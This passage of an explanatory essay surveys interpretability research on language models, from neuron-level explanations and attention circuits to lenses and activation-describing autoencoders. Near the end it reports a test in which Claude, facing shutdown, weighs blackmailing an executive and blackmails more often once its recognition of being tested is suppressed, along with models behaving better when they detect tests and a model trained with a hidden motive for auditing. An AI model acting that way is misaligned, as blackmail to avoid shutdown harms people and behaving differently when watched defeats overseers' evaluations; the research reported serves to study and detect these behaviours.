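Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The dispute is partly about definitions, since the two could agree on which texts activate a neuron and still disagree about whether those texts share one meaning.

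Another of Nanda's objections would hold under any definition. According to Hindustan Times, he says one can explain some of what a neuron does, but it is hard to guarantee that the explanation is complete, and neurons can do things in combination that none of them does alone. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks.

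The sizes in GPT-2 XL support this concern. Its 307,200 neurons all write into a residual stream only 1,600 numbers wide, or 192 neurons per dimension. At most 1,600 of their output vectors can be at right angles to one another. So even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their contributions would overlap in the stream. Later layers would have to separate them, and the overlap would remain an obstacle to reading the model. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2022 that superposition can occur in such shared vectors as well as in neurons.

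### Testing the descriptions

The essay promised a technical companion paper, and Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and two colleagues published it on 10 November 2026. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its feed-forward parts for each token. Tigges and colleagues first removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every pass, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They then grouped each neuron's strong responses by which parts of the network cause them and which use the result. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

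AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested what the descriptions could do:

- A judge model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Where a neuron was strongly active, activity simulated from its description undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that could be undone.
- Agents used them to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

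The first test is easy. A vague description will often pass because random passages mostly have nothing to do with the neuron's subject. The second is much harder and gives better evidence, though it covers only strong activity. Bushnaq's caution about autoencoders also applies to the 2.9%, because a small rise in prediction error can represent a lot of training. Tigges and colleagues are more moderate than the essay. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and claim that a neuron's important responses serve a few functions, which a short description can capture.

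Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by studying how neurons affect a model's output, as part of a fellowship at Anthropic. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to both a password-cracking program and a book of the Bible. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. John does not appear in an automated description of what activates the neuron. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so finding one neuron is usually not enough to read a fact.

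All of these results depend on the texts that researchers choose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) asks how well the descriptions would work on gibberish, on newly invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). A description that works on ordinary text could fail on the inputs that safety researchers worry about.

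Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested practical uses of neurons in a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons chosen by their meaning detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind had similarly found that simple probes outperformed autoencoder features. Neurons did better at steering a model's behaviour, where adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream worked about as well as trained methods. Inspecting neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model by further training.

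## How much of a Transformer's computation has been traced?

To explain a behaviour, researchers have to find which parts of a network pass information to which, as well as what each neuron does. Barez and colleagues liken this search for circuits to the earlier extraction of automata from recurrent networks. An LSTM carries all information from earlier positions in its state, but in a Transformer any attention head can fetch information from any earlier position, so most tracing begins with the heads.

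### Where a head attends and what it copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, analysed small models with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. A head has four matrices, Q, K, V and O, which produce its queries, keys, values and output. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual stream vectors at positions i and j, then, leaving out the division by √d,

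score of j at i = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ

what i receives from j = αᵢⱼ(OV)xⱼ

The product QᵀK (the QK circuit) determines where an attention head attends, and the product OV (the OV circuit) determines what the head copies from there. The two circuits interact only through the attention weight αᵢⱼ.

In a one-layer model, xⱼ is the vector for the token at position j, so multiplying out the matrices gives two tables that cover every possible text. One holds an attention score for every pair of tokens, and the other shows how attending to any token changes the score of every possible next token. An analyst can read the model's behaviour, including its mistakes, from the largest entries. Suppose a head makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and attending to "keep" raises the scores of "mind" and "bay". This helps the model predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But the OV circuit doesn't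 depend on which token is attending, so the head must also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the algorithms these one-layer models use were no longer a mystery, but that each model was too large for anyone to hold in their head.

### Completing a repeated sequence

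With two layers, heads can work together. The best-known result is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. After "A B C A", it predicts B:

1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the stream. The position of B now also holds "after A".
2. In the second layer, the last A produces a query that matches keys marked "after A".
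3. The induction head attends to B, and its OV circuit raises the score of B as the next token.

The scores below are invented. The start token gets a moderate score because it acts as an attention sink when nothing matches.

| Token | Added by the first-layer head | Score at the last A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | nothing | 3 | 5% |
| A | "after start" | 0 | 0.2% |
| B | "after A" | 6 | 95% |
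| C | "after B" | 0 | 0.2% |
| A | "after C" | 0 | 0.2% |

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions even though they could not rely on ordinary word statistics. The attention pattern shows that the model copied B but not why it chose B, which depends on what a different head wrote one layer earlier.

Large models also form many induction heads. But feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of a standard Transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with these blocks. Elhage and colleagues therefore estimated that analyzing attention alone could explain less than a third of the parameters.

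### A circuit for choosing a name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced a natural behaviour in GPT-2 small, which has feed-forward blocks and 144 attention heads. The task, called indirect object identification, is to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, here "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name scored 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

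To find the heads responsible, the researchers used path patching. They ran the model on one of these sentences and on a version with three unrelated names. They then replaced one head's output with its output from the second run, but only along the direct route to the part they were studying. Other heads kept their original activity. They began with the heads that directly affect the final scores, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on backwards. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes:

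| Class | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | the word after the first "John" | the first "John" | Record which name came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | the second "John" | the first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | the word after the first "John" | Send the same signal by another route |
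| S-inhibition heads | the final "to" | the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | the final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | the final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | the final "to" | varies | Take over if the name movers are missing |

Together the heads find the names, rule out the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues also tested the roles separately. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among its five highest-scoring outputs over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. When they patched the S-inhibition heads' signal, the name movers attended more to "John". The induction heads unexpectedly point to a position in this task instead of predicting the next word, so a head's role in one task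 does not reliably predict its role in another.

### Why backup heads mislead ablation

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the right name's lead fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had taken over. Invented numbers show what this does to an ablation study:

| Heads removed | Lead of "Mary" over "John" |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 |
| Name movers | 2.8 |
| Backup heads | 3.0 |
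| Both | 0 |

Removing only the name movers or only their backups would suggest that neither group matters much, although the intact model relies on the name movers, not the backups. The LSTM's sentiment unit could also be removed with little effect, but there the other cells already held much of the same information. Some backup heads change their output when the name movers are removed, so the ablation measures a network that behaves differently from the original. Path patching avoids this by preventing other heads from responding. Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

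Redundancy also makes it hard to check whether a circuit is complete. The circuit kept 87% of the lead when the researchers replaced everything outside its 26 heads with average activity. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 3% of the full model's lead, so a high score can't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses. A stricter test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checks whether the two still agree. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers searched for bad cases. In the worst case they found, the leads differed by 3.09, almost as much as the original lead. The smaller circuit did about as badly on this test.

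The account did lead to a correct prediction. If GPT-2 rules out repeated names, repeating the correct name, "Mary", should cause errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added, GPT-2 gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also left the feed-forward blocks unexplained, although GPT-2 couldn't do the task when they removed all but the first.

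The circuit also does not explain every failure. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small completed only 79.7% of a different set of prompts correctly.

### Attribution graphs

Heads are large units that take part in many unrelated tasks, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, traced features instead. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what a feed-forward block will output from what enters it. At layer k, it computes

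aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ

Here xₖ is the residual stream, aₖ lists how active each feature is, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The predicted output ŷₖ is the sum of contributions from the features of this layer and all earlier ones, so one feature can replace a chain of near-identical features in successive layers.

A replacement model uses these predictions in place of all the feed-forward blocks and keeps the original attention layers. For an 18-layer model, a replacement built with a transcoder of 10 million features had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

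To study one prompt, the researchers build a local version. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original's, and they fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. The error terms guarantee that the local version reproduces the original output exactly, so this match is not evidence that the mechanism is right.

With these values fixed, a feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow. For example, a feature that promotes "Austin" might receive 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a "capital" feature and 0.5 from an error term. One eighth of its input would then be unexplained, because no arrows lead into an error term.

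*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and a shortcut that skipped "Texas". Replacing the Texas features with California features in the original model made it answer "Sacramento".

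Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude writes rhyming couplets. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to find the rhyme only when it reached the last word. They then tried suppressing these features and adding one for "green" at different positions. The edit changed the probability of the final word only when they made it at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

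Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Explaining why a head attended somewhere

One reason these graphs fail is that they hold attention patterns fixed. They include the OV circuits but not the QK circuits, so they show what information moved between positions but not why it moved.

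For example, Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph contains an arrow from the first "Sally" to the prediction, which shows only that the model copied the name. Research on induction heads in a two-layer model had already explained this kind of copying better. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but didn't show how the model determined that B was correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this gap made their graphs essentially useless.

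Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of the missing part. They used sparse autoencoders to write the streams at the two positions as sums of features:

xᵢ = Σ aₘfₘ + remainder

xⱼ = Σ bₙfₙ + remainder

where aₘ and bₙ are the strengths of features fₘ and fₙ. Substituting these into the formula for the attention score splits it into one term for each pair of features:

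aₘbₙfₘᵀ(QᵀK)fₙ

plus terms for the remainders. A large positive term means that the feature at i draws attention to the feature at j. With 100 active features on each side there are already 10,000 pairs, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

They also had to find which heads were responsible for each arrow. Information can pass between features several layers apart through many sequences of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping a layer, there are 371,293 routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing features at every layer, so that no arrow passes through a chain of heads. Several heads in the same layer can still contribute to one arrow, so they calculated each head's share.

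In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copied the name attended to "Sally" both because it was a name and because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers weakened the aunt-or-uncle feature only where these heads compute their keys, the copying stopped and Claude predicted generic aunts' names instead. This induction is less literal than matching "after A". In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, and moving that feature to another option could change the model's answer. The researchers couldn't fully explain how the feature arose, because error terms hid its inputs.

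The method also revealed an unexpected mechanism. When Claude was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they clashed. Claude didn't seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

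Compensation between heads was also a problem in the Aunt Sally experiment, where the researchers had to edit roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they stopped the other heads from changing their attention, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect.

Kamath and colleagues explain attention scores, but softmax converts these into weights that each depend on the scores at other positions too. A full explanation would also have to cover why a head didn't attend elsewhere, and finding the features that suppress attention still takes manual work. Kamath and colleagues also labelled heads by their role in a single prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive tool for studying what a head does across many texts. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presented another way to find the features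 that cause a head to attend to a particular token.

### Training attention to be sparse

Ordinary training doesn't reward simple mechanisms. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained finished models to use as few attention connections as possible. They gave each connection a gate that is open with probability σ(q·k), where q is the query and k is the key. A closed gate sets that connection's weight to exactly zero. The remaining weights don't have to sum to 1, so a head can attend to nothing.

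Training minimised the number of open gates while keeping prediction error close to a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, or fewer than ten per head on the 64-token texts it was given, and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%.

| Test on GPT-2 | Ordinary model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Heads needed for 90% of the model's preference when copying a letter sequence | 61 | 9 |
| Heads carrying 80% of the influence of "large" on its opposite, "small" | more than 40 | 5 |

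On other tasks, including indirect object identification, circuits in the two sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Sparsity also made it possible to attribute a graph's arrows to heads in minutes instead of hours.

The target error was slightly higher than the original error, at 3.50 versus 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 versus 2.25 for OLMo. These differences raise perplexity by about 2% and 4%. The result is weakened by the short texts, which had at most 512 tokens, and by the researchers' method of ranking heads by patching them one at a time, which can overlook backup heads. Still, it is good evidence that much of the complexity in attention isn't necessary for a Transformer's performance.

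### Training with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made the model's weights sparse. About one weight in a thousand is nonzero, according to DAIR.AI Academy's summary. Each neuron therefore connects to only a few others, so there are fewer paths to trace.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* compared sparse and dense models with similar prediction error on a set of simple tasks, and pruned each to the smallest circuit that could do the task. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. They were also necessary, because removing only those circuits severely damaged performance. A post with the same title (leogao, 2025) adds that the circuits consist of individual neurons and attention channels, where earlier work often identified only whole attention heads, and that they hold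 across inputs. An attribution graph, by contrast, describes a single prompt.

Sparse weights reduce capability much more than sparse attention does. According to the abstract of the ICML conference version, sparser weights make a model more interpretable but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains a challenge. GPT-2 small has more parameters than that, and the LSTMs in which researchers found readable cells have about as many. Sparse models also take a lot of computation. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has matrices with 10 billion entries, and ordinary hardware processes the zeros too.

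Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between its activations and the dense model's. The results are preliminary.

### Can AI do the labelling?

People still do much of the work of reading a graph. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels for features, but generally found human labels more reliable. They also grouped related features by hand because no automated method they tried was good enough. Human labels can be wrong too. From example texts, the researchers thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but tests on all two-digit additions showed that it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

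Sparse weights may be easier to label automatically. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* introduces a pipeline of language models meant to explain single weights across the whole training distribution, rather than on one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also studies single weights, and cites a LessWrong post titled *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The concern in that title is reasonable because a pruned circuit can perform a task using a mechanism that the full model doesn't normally use.

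Testing automated researchers on famous circuits is also risky, because an AI agent that appears to discover such a circuit may be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 and refers to published work on them. GPT-5 credits that work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

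### What share of a model's behaviour do these methods cover?

Nobody has measured this share for a large model. The figure of one quarter refers to prompts that researchers chose to study, and it counts satisfying insights, not complete explanations. Ameisen and colleagues do measure how complete a graph is for one prompt. Their score is the share of the inputs to a graph's nodes that doesn't come from error terms, with more influential nodes counting for more. Pruning makes a graph easier to read, but the discarded nodes then count as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, the trade-off was:

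| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can study 27 nodes fairly easily, but by this measure those nodes leave 42% of the computation unexplained. Part of the explanation for the other 58% may also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature's activity, the effects one layer later were similar in the local replacement model and the original model, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

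An explanation of one prompt may not apply to the next. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Unusual inputs are even harder to explain. When the researchers gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graph couldn't show what in the request had led to the refusal, which a safety researcher would want to know.

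In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues explained a much larger share of what their Sokoban LSTM does, but that network only plays Sokoban. GPT-2 small can continue almost any English text, and indirect object identification is a tiny part of that. The low coverage of language models therefore reflects both how many things they do and how Transformers work. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, which introduced the Claude results, Anthropic acknowledges that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

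## Can a Transformer's hidden activity be put into words?

Tracing how a model reaches an answer takes a lot of work for every prompt. It takes less work to translate the residual stream at one position, partway through the model, into words without working out how the model produced it. An obvious starting point was the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for the next token.

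### Reading a layer early

In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied that matrix to the streams of earlier layers. This technique, called the logit lens, shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains the idea behind it, which is that the prediction builds up gradually as each layer makes a small update. The paper also applies lenses to the modern recurrent models Mamba and RWKV.

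The logit lens assumes that a direction in the stream means the same thing in every layer. This is roughly true near the end of a model but often false earlier. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reports that, on one text, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The paper proposes a tuned lens, which first passes the stream through a linear map, trained separately for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens gave readable predictions in earlier layers and had much lower perplexity than the logit lens.

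Training the map to match the final prediction can hide the model's intermediate steps. Suppose a model has to identify a spider before it can say how many legs the animal has. The map is trained to predict "eight", so it may not show "spider". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that the tuned lens tends to skip such steps and show the answer. The paper introduced the Jacobian lens, which measures what the stream causes instead of what it predicts.

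If h is the stream at position t in some layer, a small change to h alters the final stream at t and at later positions t′. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes this effect. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

A Jacobian from a single text would mix the word a direction stands for with whatever that text happens to do with it. The average keeps the words that a direction tends to make the model produce in many contexts, now or later. With W standing for the output matrix and "norm" for the normalising step, the three lenses are:

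| Lens | Formula | Where the map comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | softmax(W norm(h)) | There is no map |
| Tuned | softmax(W norm(Ah + b)) | Training to match the final prediction |
| Jacobian | softmax(W norm(Jh)) | The average effect of h on the final stream |

As a simplified example, suppose the stream has two numbers, and W uses the first as the score for "spider" and the second as the score for "ant". A middle layer stores them in the opposite order, and later layers swap them back. If h is (0.1, 0.9) at the middle layer, the logit lens wrongly ranks "ant" first. J swaps the numbers to give (0.9, 0.1), so the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first.

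Some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, group similar activations, compute a Jacobian for each group and learn a weight for each. The learned weights mostly discard the bad groups. In their tests, this version showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they gave it "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens assigns a vector to every token, so they could test whether Claude was using the "spider" vector. When they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the stream and left everything else unchanged, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

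On 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, as one would expect if Claude first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the "spider" vector already contained some of "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly, both swaps should work in the same layers.

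Several computations can also use the same vector. When researchers replaced the vector for "France" with the one for "China", Claude gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed most often where the lens had shown the original word only weakly, so Claude may represent small numbers in a form that the lens can't detect.

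Another experiment compared the lens vectors with the rest of the stream. For each unstated concept, the researchers averaged Claude's activity over prompts that imply the concept in different ways, which gave them a representation built without the lens. They split this representation into a part made of at most 25 lens vectors and a remainder, then repeated the swaps on 90 prompts.

| What they swapped | Answer changed as expected |
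|---|---|
| Lens part (roughly 10% to 15% of the variance) | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens vectors held fixed | 6% |

The small part that the lens can read therefore had most of the effect. The remainder had much of its effect because later layers converted it into lens vectors.

### What Claude can do without these words

Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such combinations the J-space. About 25 lens vectors are typically active at a position in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the variance in the stream. To see what depends on these vectors, the researchers removed the ten strongest at every position across a band of layers, except any for words that Claude was about to output.

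Claude still answered multiple-choice knowledge questions, found answers in a passage, classified sentiment and judged grammar about as well as before. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets were worse than those of the intact Haiku 4.5. On two-step questions like the one about the spider, removal across the widest band of layers reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Performance on maths problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once, perhaps because the written steps replaced what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

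So a lot of useful processing never shows up in the lens. Claude tracks line length, as one of Karpathy's LSTM cells did, and when it continued a text of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places. But the lens showed no numbers while it did so, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. Someone relying on the lens alone would have missed this tracking, which is one of the easiest things to see in a small LSTM. When the researchers asked Claude how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

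A word can also appear in the lens without affecting the task. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task was. Swapping it for "French" changed Claude's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when the task was to name a famous author, but Claude still wrote fluent Spanish when the task was to continue the passage.

The format also has limits. Each vector stands for one token, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense, and nearly all are noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing that Claude could put into words or the lens fails to read what is there.

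Even so, the lens can reveal things that matter for safety. In one test, Claude reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fake" and "fictional", Claude wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Claude's good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. The researchers don't claim that the lens would reveal every harmful plan, since a well-practised one might bypass these vectors, as line-breaking does.

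### Describing an activation in sentences

Two months before the Jacobian lens, Anthropic had published a method that produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a token's vector, and writes a description of it.
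2. The reconstructor reads only the description, and produces an activation ĥ.
3. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns from the error directly, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

A description that leaves out something important should make h harder to rebuild, so training doesn't require anyone to supply correct descriptions. The researchers score the reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. They first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

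This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. Early training on summaries and a penalty in later training kept the text in ordinary English, but a false sentence may not lower the verbaliser's score if the reconstructor has learned to ignore it. The Jacobian lens experiments reveal another weakness in the score. Multi-step reasoning can depend mostly on a small part of the variance, so a description that recovers 70% of the variance could still miss what matters most.

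The researchers tried the method on the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The description of Claude's activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between them to Claude's stream changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured something Claude used. But it also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text.

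Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such inventions usually fit the theme. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might mention a king the text never names. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Invented accounts of the model's reasoning are much harder to catch than invented quotations, which a reader can check against the text.

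Researchers can test that kind of claim by planting something for the method to find. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an exercise with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor without access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the method's descriptions, and in less than 3% without them, even with other interpretability tools. A motive that arose by itself might be harder or easier to find than a planted one.

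The method has also helped researchers find the cause of a fault that nobody planted. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English. The descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was "really" Russian. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in other languages. Because they found the data itself, they didn't have to take the descriptions on trust.

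The descriptions also suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. The difference is in the expected direction, but there is no independent record of what Claude suspected to check the descriptions against. The verbaliser also needs much more computation than a lens, which makes it far harder to run on long texts. It writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, while a lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer before the usual output step.

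### Two laboratories change their priorities

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that progress towards that goal, including their own, had disappointed them. The obstacles they listed included superposition, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders and the way models compensate for removed parts. They added that models increasingly use tools and act over many turns, so there is more to explain than a single pass through the network. Few of these problems are specific to attention, and I expect a recurrent model of similar ability would present most of them.

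Nanda's team now chooses a practical task, tries the simplest method first and judges methods by whether they help with the task. Its main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests of Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour because the model was so good at recognising tests. Subtracting one vector associated with that recognition raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. Researchers had derived the vector from one pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The team still considers full reverse-engineering a reasonable bet for some researchers, but no longer thinks useful work requires it.

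A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its reasons include real incidents that need investigating and a concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of what they compute. Lindsey considers translating activity into text one of the tractable approaches. Anthropic already uses it for some of its monitoring, but not as a main line of defence, because the tools aren't reliable enough. Cammarata, by contrast, thinks the outlook for understanding networks through their own neurons and circuits may be far better than researchers had feared.

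## What do side-by-side tests of recurrent and attention models show?

Researchers developed most lenses and circuit-tracing methods on Transformers, while the best-known accounts of single cells come from LSTMs. A fair comparison would apply the same method to an LSTM and a Transformer trained on the same data and matched in size and accuracy. Otherwise, a large Transformer could be harder to interpret than a small LSTM because of its size or ability rather than its attention. The studies that come closest to this standard compare Transformers with newer recurrent models, not LSTMs.

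### Finding the words that mattered

Saliency methods score how important each input word was to one prediction. Many need only the network's inputs, outputs and gradients, so they work on either architecture. The simplest multiplies a word's vector by the gradient.

Using the gradient to measure an input's contribution fails when a function has levelled off. If the output is tanh(3x) and x is 1, the input has raised the output from 0 to 0.995, but the gradient at that point is only 0.03, so the method attributes almost none of the output to the input. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a blank input to the real one, which attributes the full 0.995 to the input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

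*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) tested all three saliency methods on language models trained on the same Wikipedia text. The LSTM had 162 million parameters and a perplexity of 37.7. The Transformer had 247 million parameters and a perplexity of 18.0, which means it was much better at predicting text.

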